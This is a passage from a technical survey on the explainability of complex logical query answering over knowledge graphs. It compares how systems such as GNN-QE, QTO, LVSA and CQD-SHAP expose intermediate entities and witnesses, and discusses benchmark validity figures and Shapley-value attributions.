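| I | civil engineering, shipbuilding | video games, media, airlines, publishing, broadcasting, entertainment | civil engineering, 1st |
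| U | West Point, Yale, Newcastle | Minnesota, Princeton, Brown, Edinburgh, George Washington, Rutgers | University of Utah, 26th |

According to the test graph, all twelve entities in the third column are wrong. A user can see that GNN-QE found both recorded industries but also added others unrelated to ships. The display lists names without scores, so it doesn't show how much weight "video games" had when the model searched for universities.

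In a longer query, the lists can help locate an error. Another test query asks which teams play a sport from an Olympics in which Greece took part. GNN-QE ranked a valid Games (the 2010 Winter Olympics) and a valid sport (ice hockey) first, but it ranked the Florida Panthers, an ice hockey team and a correct answer, 433rd. The error evidently arose in the last step, from sports to teams.

The training loss compares only the final scores with the correct answers. Zhu and colleagues also block the training signal from reaching the earlier steps of a chain, because they found it very noisy there. The scores for I are still firmly tied to real industries, because steps 1 to 4 are exactly what GNN-QE would do for the single-link query industry(HarlandWolff, I), and its training examples include single-link queries.

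The set for I is the same for every university, whether the user wants to know about Utah or Yale. In step 5, the network mixes signals from all the industries inside each university's vector before it produces a score, so it never scores the pair "civil engineering, Utah" separately. To find out whether civil engineering mattered for Utah, a researcher could set the industry's score to zero, rerun the second step and see how far Utah falls.

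Training on whole queries helps accuracy. On the 2p queries of FB15k-237, GNN-QE reached an MRR of 14.7, against 11.6 for CQD-Beam, although it did worse on single links (42.8 against 46.7). Adding up the entity scores above 0.5 also gives a rough estimate of how many entities belong in a set. On FB15k-237, this estimate had an average rank correlation of 0.94 with the true number of answers. Zhu and colleagues tested it on final answers, so it is unclear how well it would count entities at intermediate steps.

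### Hidden blocks in FuzzQE

Chen, Hu and Sun (2021), in *Fuzzy Logic Based Logical Query Answering on Knowledge Graphs*, apply the same logical formulas to something less readable. Their system, FuzzQE, imagines all entities divided into d blocks. A query's vector S holds, for each block, the probability that the block belongs to the answer set. An entity's vector p holds the probabilities that the entity falls into each block. The entity's score is the sum of the products,

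score = S₁p₁ + S₂p₂ + … + S_d p_d.

The blocks are learned during training and have no names. A user who wants entity names at an intermediate node has to use the scoring formula to rank every entity against the vector there.

In FuzzQE, such a ranking leaves out information that the next step uses. Suppose there are two blocks and an entity has p = (0.5, 0.5). If two conditions have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), the entity scores 0.5 on each. FuzzQE's "and" multiplies the vectors block by block, which gives (0, 0), so the entity scores 0 on the combined query. If both conditions have the vector (1, 0), the entity again scores 0.5 on each, but its combined score is 0.5. A reader therefore can't check the combined score from the lists alone, as they can in GNN-QE, where two scores of 0.5 always combine to 0.25.

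In exchange, FuzzQE is fast, because it doesn't score every entity at every step. Chen and colleagues measured 0.3 milliseconds per query on FB15k-237, compared with 13.9 for CQD. On the larger graph NELL995, FuzzQE took 0.4 milliseconds and CQD took 68.1.

### One model for many graphs

GNN-QE learns a vector for each relation in its training graph, so it can't handle a graph with new relations. *A Foundation Model for Zero-shot Logical Query Reasoning* (Galkin, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) removes this restriction with UltraQuery, which keeps GNN-QE's fuzzy sets and logical formulas but computes relation vectors from whichever graph it is given. It builds a second, smaller graph whose nodes are the relations and whose edges record how relations connect, such as when one ends at entities where another begins. There are only four kinds of these edges, and they exist for any knowledge graph,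 so what the model learns about them carries over to new graphs.

Galkin and colleagues trained UltraQuery on queries from FB15k-237 and ran it without further training on 22 other datasets. It averaged an MRR of 30.9 on queries without negation across all 23, against 19.6 for the best available alternatives. Most of that lead comes from 11 datasets with new entities and relations, where the only alternative was a simple rule that scored 1.4. On the three standard graphs, UltraQuery averaged 41.1, below QTO's 46.8. Its main advantage for readability is that a user can get the same kind of entity list from a new graph without training a new model.

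Galkin and colleagues also found a problem with soft sets, which they call the multi-source propagation issue. During training on single links, a network always starts from one entity, but from the second step of a query onwards it may start from many. A version trained only on single links averaged 24.2. Setting all low intermediate scores to zero raised this to 27.9, and training on complex queries, as in the main model, gave 30.9. The cutoff also helps with explanation because entities below it have no influence on the next step, so a user can rule them out. Without a cutoff, many weak candidates, none of which would appear in a short list, may jointly affect the answer.

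A high score doesn't reveal whether UltraQuery looked a fact up or predicted it. Its scores for easy and hard answers overlap, whereas QTO reserves a score of 1 for stored links. (Galkin and colleagues describe UltraQuery as good at "faithfulness", but they use the word for recovering easy answers, not for reporting what determined an output.)

### Vectors, boxes and distributions

GQE, Query2Box and BetaE keep no scores for entities in the middle of a query. Cochez and colleagues describe how each one works:

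- GQE (Graph Query Embedding) starts from the anchor's vector and follows a relation by multiplying the vector by a matrix that belongs to that relation. For "and", it passes the vectors of the branches through a small network, averages the results and multiplies by another matrix.
- Query2Box represents a query as a box with a centre and a size. It moves the box to follow a relation and intersects boxes for "and". An entity's rank depends on its distance from the box, with distance inside the box counting for less.
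- BetaE, Ren and Leskovec's system, uses a set of Beta distributions, which are curves over the range from 0 to 1 with two parameters each. Replacing the parameters by their reciprocals flips the curve and serves as "not".

Anyone can still produce names for an intermediate node by taking its vector, box or distribution, measuring every entity's distance from it with the formula the system uses for final answers, and listing the nearest entities. Luus, Sen and colleagues (2021) suggest this in *Logic Embeddings for Complex Query Answering* for their own system, which replaces each vector entry with a range of truth values. They write that nearest neighbours "can provide some explainability".

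The caution is justified because, as with CQD-CO's virtual entities, the next step uses the vector and not the names. Suppose GQE reaches the vector (0.8, 0.6) in the middle of a query, and two proteins have the vectors P1 = (1, 0) and P2 = (0, 1). The dot products are 0.8 and 0.6, so the list puts P1 first. Now suppose the matrix for the next relation multiplies the first number by 0.1 and leaves the second unchanged. The query's vector becomes (0.08, 0.6), which points in almost the same direction as P2's vector would after this step, so the query returns the answers P2 would lead to, even though the list put P1 first.

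How far training prevents this depends on the examples. In these three systems, the vector at an intermediate node is also the vector for a complete, shorter query. For example, the intermediate vector in assoc(t, P) ∧ interacts(P, D) is the vector for assoc(t, P), and training on single links pulls it towards the proteins associated with t. The second node of a 3p query is trained in the same way if the training set includes 2p queries. With such training, the entities nearest an intermediate vector are some evidence of what the system would answer if the query stopped there, but whether they led to the final answer is a separate question.

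The way a model handles "and" and "or" can also limit what its intermediate nodes reveal. Chen and colleagues point out that averaging, as in GQE, lets an entity halfway between two query vectors score higher for "both conditions" than for either condition alone. The top-ranked entity at an "and" node may therefore match both conditions poorly. Query2Box gives no intermediate list at an "or" node, because it splits the query into separate queries, each with its own boxes.

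### Predictions at the nodes of the query graph

MPQE (*Message Passing Query Embedding*; Daza and Cochez, 2020) and StarQE treat the query as a small graph, with its anchors and variables as nodes, and pass messages over it. MPQE starts each anchor with its entity's embedding and each variable with an embedding of its type. For example, an unnamed protein in the middle of a query starts with the general vector for "protein". The neural network then updates all the node vectors together, usually for two rounds. To get a vector for the whole query, MPQE sums the node vectors, pools them in another way, or uses the target node's vector.

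After the last round, a program can compare the vector at the protein node with the embeddings of actual proteins and display the closest. Cochez and colleagues meant this kind of visualization when they credited MPQE and StarQE with partial explanations. The visualization in the body of Daza and Cochez's paper instead plots, in two dimensions, the embeddings of 200 entities of each type from a graph of the Amsterdam Museum's collection. Entities of the same type formed clusters under MPQE but not under GQE. This is evidence that MPQE's embeddings capture types, but it doesn't establish that the network's vector for an unnamed maker or location lies near the embedding of the correct entity.

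MPQE's training gives little reason to expect an intermediate node's vector to resemble a witness, an entity that could fill that node. The loss compares the vector for the whole query with one correct answer and one wrong entity of the same type, and never compares an intermediate node with a witness. In the version that adds up the node vectors, a query that reaches a drug through a protein uses the protein node's vector only as one part of a sum that should resemble the drug. Daza and Cochez also trained MPQE only on single-link queries, which have no intermediate nodes, and it still did much better than chance on complex queries.

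StarQE extends the approach to facts with qualifiers, such as the degree that Einstein earned at a particular university. *Query Embedding on Hyper-relational Knowledge Graphs* (2021) reports that it ranked correct answers first (Hits@1) 51.8% of the time on ip queries, compared with 3.3% for a baseline that used only the basic triples. Those figures show that qualifiers help to find the target, but they don't measure the intermediate nodes.

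### Why the training queries belong to the explanation

A reader may accept that MPQE placed a certain protein near the middle node and still ask why. CQD's link predictor learns from stored triples, so a full explanation of its scores would at least involve those triples, and some methods try to attribute a prediction to a few of them. GQE, BetaE, GNN-QE and MPQE also learn from generated queries, so a full explanation of their predictions would also have to account for those queries.

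The standard training set for FB15k-237 has 149,689 queries for each of five shapes without negation and 14,968 for each of five with negation, or about 823,000 in all. Training on each query changes parameters that many other queries use. A 2p query about Lawrence's films may adjust the matrix for "genre", the embedding of "comedy" and the network that handles "and" in later examples. In systems that train against random wrong answers, it can also push away the embedding of an entity that has nothing to do with films. The final parameters result from all these adjustments, so a full explanation of any prediction would have to include every training query.

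Researchers also can't easily explain a prediction by pointing to a few decisive training queries. The same stored fact can appear in many generated queries, so if one is removed, the model can learn much the same thing from the others. GNN-QE's results give an idea of how much repetition there is. With 1% of the training queries, it was about as accurate as BetaE trained on all of them for queries without negation, and more accurate for queries with negation. Few individual queries are likely to be necessary for a prediction, even if the training set as a whole is.

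### Separate choices can produce an impossible pair

Ranking answer variables separately loses the connection between them, which is why NS3 ranks whole tuples. Reading intermediate variables separately has the same effect, even if every score is exact. The query about Greece and the Olympics has two unnamed positions, a Games G and a sport S. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system gives the links these scores and gives 0 to every other link:

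| Link | Score |
|---|---|
| Greece took part in the 2010 Winter Olympics | 0.9 |
| Greece took part in the 2012 Summer Olympics | 0.8 |
| The 2010 Winter Olympics included ice hockey | 0.6 |
| The 2012 Summer Olympics included soccer | 0.9 |

The scores for G are 0.9 for the Winter Games and 0.8 for the Summer Games. The product gives ice hockey a score of 0.9 · 0.6 = 0.54 for S and soccer a score of 0.8 · 0.9 = 0.72. The highest-scoring Games is the 2010 Winter Olympics and the highest-scoring sport is soccer, but the link between them has a score of 0. The valid pairs are the Winter Games with ice hockey and the Summer Games with soccer, and the second pair has the higher joint score.

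The scores in both lists are correct. The error comes from combining the top entry of each list into one witness. The lists also don't depend on which answer the user wants explained. If the user asks why the Florida Panthers appear, soccer still tops the list of sports, although the Panthers play ice hockey.

QTO avoids the problem by retracing its choices from the answer. With GNN-QE, a user could fix one choice and then ask, for example, which Games had both Greece and soccer. GNN-QE can answer this 2i query, and the result would be consistent with soccer. But it would come from a new calculation, whereas in the original one both Games contributed to the sports' scores.

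### Searching for entities or computing a vector

*Exploring the Paradigm Shift from Grounding to Skolemization for Complex Query Answering* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) divides query answering systems by how they handle a "there exists" variable. Grounding methods try actual entities as values for the variable. Lu and colleagues put CQD-Beam, QTO, GNN-QE and UltraQuery in this group. Skolemization, a technique from logic, replaces the variable with a function of what comes before it. For example, instead of trying proteins associated with disease t, the system computes f(t), which stands for a suitable protein. In BetaE, FuzzQE and similar systems, f(t) is a vector or region.

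Lu and colleagues' own system, LVSA, computes one vector per variable, in order from the anchors. A small network produces the vector for P from the disease, the relation that leads to P and the relation that leads on from it. They first train the embeddings on single links, then freeze them while this network learns from 2p and 3p queries. The loss for those queries compares only final answers, but the formula for following a relation is also fixed, so the vector for P must behave roughly like a real protein's embedding to lead to the right drugs. This ties the vector to entities more closely than in MPQE.

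The table gives average MRR over the 14 standard query shapes. ConE represents sets as angular sectors, and CLMPT passes messages over the query graph.

| System | Handling of variables | FB15k-237 | FB15k-237+H | NELL995 | NELL995+H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QTO | tries entities | 27.1 | 9.7 | 25.7 | 14.8 |
| GNN-QE | tries entities | 20.9 | 9.2 | 22.1 | 11.9 |
| LVSA | computes a vector | 22.4 | 12.2 | 24.1 | 18.2 |
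| CLMPT | computes a vector | 19.4 | 11.3 | 22.6 | 16.7 |
| ConE | computes a vector | 17.1 | 8.5 | 19.7 | 13.8 |

QTO is the most accurate on the standard benchmarks, and LVSA on the harder ones. Lu and colleagues suggest that exhaustive search benefits from stored facts, which help less when more links are missing. ConE also computes a vector but is less accurate than QTO on all four benchmarks, so computing a vector isn't enough to gain LVSA's advantage. At about the same accuracy as CQD-Beam, LVSA answered 2 to 15 times as many queries per second.

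To judge readability, Lu and colleagues took the entity nearest to each intermediate vector. They counted it as correct if the rest of the query could still hold with that entity in place. They also checked whether whole chains of entities were valid. These are the percentages correct on FB15k-237, where V₁ and V₂ are the first and second intermediate variables:

| System | 2p: V₁ | 2p: chain | 3p: V₁ | 3p: V₂ | 3p: chain |
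|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LVSA | 40.3 | 66.1 | 51.3 | 24.9 | 34.4 |
| CLMPT | 31.9 | 41.2 | 46.9 | 16.7 | 19.0 |
| ConE | 25.2 | 0.7 | 33.1 | 10.2 | 0.1 |

For LVSA and CLMPT on 2p queries, chains are correct more often than V₁. A valid chain contains a valid V₁, so the two measures must use different cases or ways of counting, and comparisons within a column are safer than comparisons across columns. On 2p queries, ConE is not far behind CLMPT at naming V₁, but its chains are almost never valid, while CLMPT's are valid 41.2% of the time. A system can therefore do passably on each variable and still give a user almost no usable witnesses.

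In one of Lu and colleagues' examples, LVSA and CLMPT both reach the correct answer, Cisco. The entity nearest to LVSA's intermediate vector is "Computer", an economic sector, while the entity nearest to CLMPT's is a music album. Lu and colleagues conclude that CLMPT's reasoning was flawed. That may be true, but CLMPT never had to match its intermediate vector to an entity, so the vector may have held useful information that the album's name doesn't convey. Replacing the vector with the album's own embedding and checking whether Cisco still ranks highly would help to distinguish these possibilities.

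## How often the reported intermediate entities are right

A system can rank every correct answer at the top of its list and still have reached those answers through the wrong entity. Arakelyan and colleagues found such a case when they inspected CQD-Beam's output for a question about the medieval philosopher Thomas Aquinas: which international organisations include his country of nationality? As a logical query, this is

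∃C: nationality(Aquinas, C) ∧ memberOf(C, O).

Four organisations are correct: the OECD, the European Union, NATO and the World Trade Organisation. CQD-Beam ranked them in the first four places, which earns the best possible score on any ranking measure. But it displayed the wrong country for C. Aquinas's nationality in the graph is Italy, and CQD-Beam chose a related country instead.

The answers were correct despite the mistake because many countries would have led to them. France and Germany, for example, belong to the same four organisations as Italy, so confusing one of these countries with another doesn't change the answers here. It would if the user asked for the capital of Aquinas's country. The display is faithful because it names the country that CQD-Beam used, so a user can see the faulty step even though the answers are correct. Finding the error requires looking up only one fact.

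"Wrong" here means wrong according to the graph. Aquinas was born in the Kingdom of Sicily in the 1220s, centuries before an Italian state existed, so "Italy" is a convention. Any test that compares witnesses with a graph is subject to such conventions and to the graph's gaps.

### QTO's witness test

To find out how often such errors occur, Bai and colleagues tested QTO's witnesses for the hard answers to the test queries. They placed each answer in the target position and used QTO's backward pass to fill in the intermediate variables. Then they checked whether the whole query held in the full graph with those entities in place. A witness for a 3p chain is invalid if any of its three links is false.

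The test covers the eight standard query shapes that have intermediate variables. The other six have none, so any correct answer would pass automatically. The table gives the percentage of valid witnesses on FB15k-237, first for correct answers that QTO ranked at the top and then for larger groups of correct answers.

| Query shape | Ranked first | Ranked in the top 3 | Ranked in the top 10 | All correct answers |
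|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2p | 88.6 | 83.7 | 77.8 | 65.7 |
| 3p | 85.1 | 79.0 | 72.3 | 56.7 |
| pi | 93.9 | 92.5 | 90.8 | 84.3 |
| ip | 91.3 | 88.4 | 85.7 | 78.7 |
| up | 90.8 | 85.7 | 79.1 | 64.8 |
| inp | 81.9 | 76.0 | 71.0 | 52.7 |
| pin | 90.3 | 87.0 | 82.5 | 68.5 |
| pni | 93.5 | 94.4 | 95.4 | 94.3 |

For answers ranked first, validity averages 89.4% over the eight shapes and ranges from 81.9% to 93.9%. For all correct answers, it averages 70.7% and ranges from 52.7% to 94.3%. Bai and colleagues attribute the difference to confidence, because answers near the top have higher scores and their witnesses are more likely to be right.

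The paper summarizes the test as showing that QTO gives valid explanations for over 90% of the answers it ranks first. This holds for five query shapes but not for 2p, 3p and inp, and the average is slightly below 90%. The abstract instead claims over 90% accuracy for each single-relation atom. That standard is easier to meet, because a witness with one false link out of three still has two true ones, but the table reports accuracy only for whole witnesses.

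Answers ranked first are also a small part of the total. In the same paper, QTO's Hits@1 on FB15k-237 is 14.3% for 2p queries, 20.6% for ip and 2.0% for pni, so the 88.6% figure for 2p covers about one hard answer in seven. If both measures weight answers in the same way, about 62% of the remaining 2p answers had a valid witness. Explanations for correct answers ranked lower, such as fortieth, are therefore likely to be wrong much more often than "over 90%" suggests.

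Results on the other two graphs show the same pattern at different levels:

| Graph | Ranked first: range | Ranked first: average | All correct answers: range | All correct answers: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB15k | 96.2–98.6 | 97.7 | 81.8–97.7 | 90.1 |
| FB15k-237 | 81.9–93.9 | 89.4 | 52.7–94.3 | 70.7 |
| NELL995 | 74.9–92.3 | 88.0 | 54.5–95.1 | 75.7 |

FB15k's figures are the least informative because many of its hidden links are close copies or reversals of links in the training graph. Gregucci and colleagues leave FB15k out of their analysis because of this leakage. The figures are lowest for inp on all three graphs. Among answers ranked first, 3p is the next lowest on FB15k-237 and NELL995.

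### A right colour and a wrong one

One query in Bai and colleagues' case studies produced both a valid and an invalid witness. The 2p query asks which sports teams have Georgia Tech's school colour as a team colour, so its intermediate variable is a colour. QTO ranked the Kansas City Royals 31st, with white as the intermediate entity. White is a valid witness because the full graph links it to both Georgia Tech and the Royals, although both links were missing from the graph QTO used.

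QTO ranked the Chicago White Sox higher, in 10th place, and explained them through black. This answer needed only one predicted link, but the witness is false, because black is not a Georgia Tech colour in the full graph. As with Aquinas, a correct answer came with a wrong intermediate entity. The pair goes against the general trend, since the lower-ranked answer, which had more links missing from the graph, got the better explanation. The percentages apply to groups of answers, so a good rank doesn't guarantee that a particular witness is right.

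### Reading the validity figures

The test does not show why the link predictor scored the links highly. QTO might connect the Royals with white because of facts about similar teams, or because white is a common team colour and gets a high score with almost any team. The witness would be valid in both cases. The test may also count some witnesses as false that are true in the real world.

Bai and colleagues report validity only for correct answers, but a user sees correct and incorrect answers together. An incorrect answer can't have a valid witness, because a valid witness would make it correct. On 2p queries, about 86% of hard answers did not rank first even after the evaluators set aside other correct answers, so at least one wrong entity ranked above or tied with each of them. QTO can also produce explanations for those wrong entities, and these will always be invalid. The table therefore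 shows how likely an explanation is to be right if the answer is right. That probability is lower when the user doesn't yet know whether the answer is right.

Negation creates a different difficulty, as in a pni query that asks which Jewish people were not nominated for a film that won at the 70th Academy Awards. For the novelist J. D. Salinger, QTO's witness is *The Full Monty*. This witness is valid because the film won an award that year and Salinger was not nominated for it, but it would be equally valid for nearly everyone else in the graph.

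Under the benchmark's "for all" reading of pni, the answers are people who were not nominated for *any* of the winning films. If Salinger is a correct answer, every winning film is a valid witness for him, and QTO only has to output one that the graph already records. This probably explains why pni has the highest figure for all correct answers and why, unlike the other shapes, its validity doesn't fall steadily as lower-ranked answers are included. Without pni, the average over all correct answers drops from 70.7% to 67.3%.

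The other two shapes with negation behave differently. In pin, the negated condition applies only to the answer, so any correct answer already satisfies it. That leaves an ordinary two-step chain to check, and validity is 68.5%, close to the 65.7% for 2p. In inp, the intermediate entity has to satisfy the negated condition, and validity falls to 52.7%. A negated condition is therefore not always easy to satisfy, though the table doesn't show whether this condition or one of the other two failed.

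### Most answers lack one link

The meaning of a validity figure also depends on how much of the witness the system had to predict. Gregucci and colleagues found that most hard answers need only one prediction. Suppose a 2p query asks for ∃P: assoc(t, P) ∧ interacts(P, D), and the graph records that protein P1 is associated with disease t but lacks the link between P1 and drug d. P1 can then serve as an anchor, and the system only has to predict interacts(P1, d), which is a 1p query. If the graph has the second link but lacks the first, the query reduces to assoc(t, P1).

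Gregucci and colleagues classified each hard answer by its easiest route. For 2p queries on FB15k-237, they found that 98.1% of hard answers reduce to a single prediction (partial-inference answers) and 1.9% need both links predicted (full-inference answers). *Counting Still Counts* has since adopted this distinction. The single-prediction share is 97.2% for 3p queries and 98.3% for up queries. On NELL995, it is only 49.5% for pi queries, and almost as many of those answers need two predictions.

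A rough calculation explains the imbalance. The FB15k-237 test set consists of about 6.6% of the graph's edges, hidden at random. On a two-step route, the chance that exactly one edge is missing is 2 · 0.066 · 0.934, or 12.3%, and the chance that both are missing is 0.066², or 0.4%. About 97% of incomplete routes are therefore missing only one edge. Choosing the easiest route for each answer raises that share further. If half of all edges were missing, a third of the incomplete routes would be missing both. Gregucci and colleagues object that the amount of hidden data is arbitrary and that real graphs don't lose edges independently.

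In longer queries, two answers with the same witness can differ in difficulty. One of their examples asks for actors in films that were shot in New York and sold on Blu-ray. Kyle Chandler and Andy Serkis both qualify through *King Kong*, and a system has to predict both facts about the film. The training graph records that Chandler appeared in it, but not that Serkis did, so the system needs two predictions to reach Chandler and three to reach Serkis.

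The phrase "reduces to a 1p query" slightly understates the work that remains, because the system doesn't know in advance which stored link to build on. When Gregucci and colleagues reran QTO, its MRR was 46.7 on real 1p queries, 16.7 on 2p answers with one missing link, and 56.4 on 3i answers with one missing link. The two stored conditions in a 3i query apply directly to the answer and rule out most wrong candidates. In a 2p query, each stored protein has its own list of predicted drugs, and the correct drug has to outrank candidates from all the lists. Similarly, Gregucci and colleagues found that CQD's MRR fell as the number of existing intermediate entities rose.

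### What stored facts do for a witness

For some answers, stored facts are enough to guarantee a valid witness. One example comes from the pi query for Canadian universities that employ a Turing Award winner. If the graph records Hinton's award and his job at the University of Toronto, but not that the university is in Canada, then the university is a hard answer. The missing link doesn't involve the intermediate entity, which is the award winner. QTO scores both of Hinton's links as 1, so its backward pass will return Hinton or someone else whose two links are both stored, and the link predictor contributes nothing to the witness. This may be why validity is much higher for pi (84.3%) than for 2p (65.7%), where the missing link always involves the intermediate entity.

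Even in a 2p query, a stored link shortens the list of candidates. If the graph records five proteins for disease t, and drug d interacts with one of them through a missing link, a program that picked one of the five at random would find a valid witness 20% of the time. With only one recorded protein, it would always succeed. A fair baseline for the witness test would choose at random among entities with at least one stored link. Bai and colleagues don't report such a baseline, so it is hard to tell how much of the 65.7% reflects good predictions.

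Their figures also provide almost no evidence about witnesses in which every link is predicted. If the two papers counted answers in the same way, only 1.9% of the 2p answers in the test needed two predictions. QTO could have found a valid witness for all of these or for none and still produced the published average, with an accuracy between 65% and 67% on the other 98.1%. If the test set were split equally between the two groups, the same system could score anywhere from about 33% to 83%.

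There is reason to expect a result in the lower part of that range. When a 2p answer needs two predictions, no valid witness for it has a stored link, since otherwise one prediction would have been enough. Every candidate that does have a stored link is therefore false. QTO scores stored links as 1, which helps it find valid witnesses for most benchmark answers. Here, however, it means that a false candidate can beat a valid witness with two predicted links, even if the prediction for the false candidate's other link is weak. Most false links score too low for this, but QTO takes the best of all the candidates, so a single false link that scores high enough leads it to choose an invalid witness.

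### Scores on the harder benchmarks

Gregucci and colleagues sampled 2p queries for FB15k-237+H and NELL995+H until they had 10,000 answers with one missing link and 10,000 with two. For 3p queries, they collected 10,000 answers each with one, two and three missing links. They also added chains of four steps (4p) and intersections of four conditions (4i), and limited each anchor and each relation to at most 20% of the answers for any query shape. For ICEWS18+H, they sorted events by date and used the first 80% for training.

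Scores fell sharply from FB15k-237 to FB15k-237+H. On 3i queries, QTO's MRR dropped from 54.6 to 10.1 and CQD's from 48.5 to 12.8. QTO had led on most query shapes in the old benchmarks, but on FB15k-237+H, CQD leads on 2i and 3i, CLMPT leads on 2p and 3p, and QTO keeps a narrow lead on pi.

To isolate the effect of stored facts, Gregucci and colleagues also made CQD-Hybrid, a small modification of CQD. It uses the same link predictor and search, but gives every stored link a score of 1 and compresses predicted scores into the range from 0 to 0.9. The table compares its MRR with that of other systems on the 2p queries of FB15k-237+H.

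| System | One link missing | Both links missing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQD-Hybrid | 15.1 | 3.5 | 4.8 |
| QTO | 14.4 | 3.8 | 4.9 |
| GNN-QE | 11.8 | 4.4 | 5.2 |
| ConE | 9.9 | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| CQD | 7.4 | 4.1 | 4.5 |
| CLMPT | 6.8 | 5.1 | 5.3 |

The order almost reverses between the first two columns. Favouring stored links doubles CQD's score when one link is missing but lowers it when both are. The same change hurts CQD more on 2i queries, where it lowers overall MRR on this benchmark from 11.3 to 6.0. This supports the suspicion that QTO's rule for stored links also ranks wrong answers higher when one recorded fact supports them.

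QTO's overall score is 4.9, well below the midpoint of about 9 between its scores for the two groups (14.4 and 3.8), even though the groups contain equal numbers of answers. This is probably because the benchmark averages scores within each query before averaging across queries, and the 10,000 easier answers come from fewer queries. The overall score therefore mostly measures performance on answers with two missing links, and the separate columns are more informative.

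It would be useful to repeat the witness test on these benchmarks, but nobody seems to have published such a test. Gregucci and colleagues report MRR and do not check intermediate entities. Abbasi and Heindorf study explanations on the harder sets, but they measure which atoms needed the link predictor, not whether the witnesses are true. Until someone runs the test, QTO's 70.7% is best read as a result for answers that mostly lack only one link.

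### Union queries and the wrong branch

Queries with "or" have their own labelling problem. Gregucci and colleagues give the example of a 2u query for films that came out in Norway or credit a make-up artist. In the full graph, *The Wolfman* satisfies both conditions and *The Exorcist* satisfies only one. The training graph lacks all three links, and the standard benchmark counts both films as hard answers of the same type.

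When Gregucci and colleagues removed answers like *The Exorcist*, GNN-QE's MRR on 2u (union) queries in FB15k-237 rose from 16.2 to 40.7, close to its 42.8 on 1p queries, and CQD's rose from 17.6 to 32.7. They conclude that the benchmark had made union queries look harder than they are, since finding one true link is enough to answer them.

However, some of the rise may come from keeping the answers that are easiest to find. The films that remain after filtering satisfy both conditions, so a system has two chances to find each of them. *The Exorcist* satisfies only one, but it is still a correct answer because "or" requires only one true condition. The benchmark wrongly labels answers with one route and answers with two as equally difficult.

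The answers that Gregucci and colleagues removed are more useful for studying explanations than the ones they kept. If a system ranks *The Exorcist* highly because it predicts the link that doesn't exist, its answer is right for the wrong reason, as in the Aquinas query. QTO's witness test can't detect this, because a 2u query has no intermediate variable and Bai and colleagues leave it out as trivially correct. The test can miss similar errors in up queries, where a protein that satisfies either of two conditions counts as valid even if the system chose it because of the condition it fails.

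### Guessing popular entities

A high score may also require no reasoning about the query. Cochez and colleagues mention that, in the work on StarQE, always naming the ten most popular answers to naively generated 3i queries gave a Hits@10 of 0.93. The researchers therefore excluded the most heavily connected entities from query generation.

3i queries are so vulnerable because a generator builds each one from three edges that meet at the same answer. An entity with 10 edges has 120 such combinations, and an entity with 100 edges has 161,700. If every combination is equally likely to become a query, the second entity is the answer more than a thousand times as often as the first, compared with ten times as often for 1p queries.

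The standard benchmarks avoid this problem by starting from an answer and working backwards, but popular entities still appear in a large share of their queries. Gregucci and colleagues found that the United States is an anchor in 30.1% of the 3i queries on FB15k-237 and in 22.5% of the 2u queries. The same imbalance could affect intermediate entities. If many queries pass through an unnamed country, a program that always named the United States might produce a fair number of valid witnesses. Bai and colleagues don't report a comparison with such a program.

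## Measuring which part of a query needed the link predictor

A witness shows which entities lead to an answer, but not how much predicted links affect the answer's rank. CQD-SHAP, which Abbasi and Heindorf first posted in October 2025 and later revised, measures this effect for each atom. It runs the query several times, each time using CQD's link predictor for some atoms and a look-up in the stored graph for the others. It records how the rank of one chosen answer changes between runs and divides the total change among the atoms.

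### Sharing credit among atoms

The division uses Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as a way to divide a group's earnings among its members. Because a member's contribution can depend on who has already joined, Shapley's method adds members one at a time, records how much the earnings change when each one joins, and averages each member's changes over all possible orders.

In CQD-SHAP the members, or players, are the atoms, and an atom joins when it switches from look-up to prediction. The payoff for a set S of predicted atoms is

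v(S) = r(∅) − r(S),

where r(S) is the answer's rank with the atoms in S predicted and the rest looked up, and r(∅) is its rank with look-up alone. A payoff of 10 means that the answer moved up ten places. In a query with n atoms, the Shapley value of atom a is

φ(a) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {a}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S of atoms that leaves out a. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the atoms in S come before a. With two atoms, φ(a) is the plain average of two changes: the effect of predicting a while the other atom is looked up, and the effect of predicting a while the other atom is also predicted.

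The atoms' values add up to r(∅) − r(all atoms), the change between look-up alone and prediction alone. A query with four atoms has 16 combinations of look-up and prediction, so CQD-SHAP can compute the values exactly. The average time per answer ranged from 11 to 36 milliseconds on FB15k-237, and the slowest case, 4p queries on NELL995+H, took 294 milliseconds.

A look-up gives an entity a score of 1 if the graph records the link and close to 0 if it doesn't. CQD-SHAP then multiplies the scores of atoms joined by "and". With two conditions, an entity with one on record still ranks above an entity with neither on record, because 1 times a tiny number is larger than a tiny number squared. Look-up alone can therefore rank a hard answer fairly high.

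### Paul Weller and Billy Joel

One of Abbasi and Heindorf's examples is a 2i query for pianists who are also rock artists. The musician Paul Weller is a hard answer. The graph records that he is a rock artist but not that he plays the piano. His rank depends on how the system handles each atom:

| Piano atom | Rock atom | Weller's rank |
|---|---|---|
| looked up | looked up | 56 |
| predicted | looked up | 33 |
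| looked up | predicted | 285 |
| predicted | predicted | 61 |

Abbasi and Heindorf give three of these ranks, along with Shapley values of +123.5 for the piano atom and −128.5 for the rock atom. The fourth rank follows from the values. If x is Weller's rank with only the rock atom predicted, then

φ(piano) = ½(56 − 33) + ½(x − 61) = 123.5,

so x − 61 = 224 and x = 285. The other atom confirms this:

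φ(rock) = ½(56 − 285) + ½(33 − 61) = −114.5 − 14 = −128.5.

The two values add up to −5, which matches the fall from 56th to 61st place. Predicting one atom improved the rank a great deal and predicting the other worsened it by slightly more, so someone who compared only the two ranks would wrongly conclude that prediction made little difference.

The graph already contains Weller's link to rock, so there is no need to predict it. Looking it up gives him the full score of 1 and gives a score near zero to anyone the graph doesn't record as a rock artist. Prediction can bring those other people's scores closer to his. The worst combination is to predict rock and look up piano. Weller's piano link is missing from the graph, so his score stays near zero, and recorded pianists with a reasonable rock score rank above him.

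CQD-SHAP can also explain answers that the benchmark counts as wrong. With both atoms predicted, CQD ranks Billy Joel first for the same query, although he is neither an easy nor a hard answer. His values are +219 for piano and +39 for rock, so look-up alone would have placed him 259th. Joel is a rock musician and a pianist, so the mistake is in the graph, although Abbasi and Heindorf present this as an incorrect prediction that a user could now debug. The large piano value would help someone maintaining the graph decide which fact to check first.

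### A missing link that gets no credit

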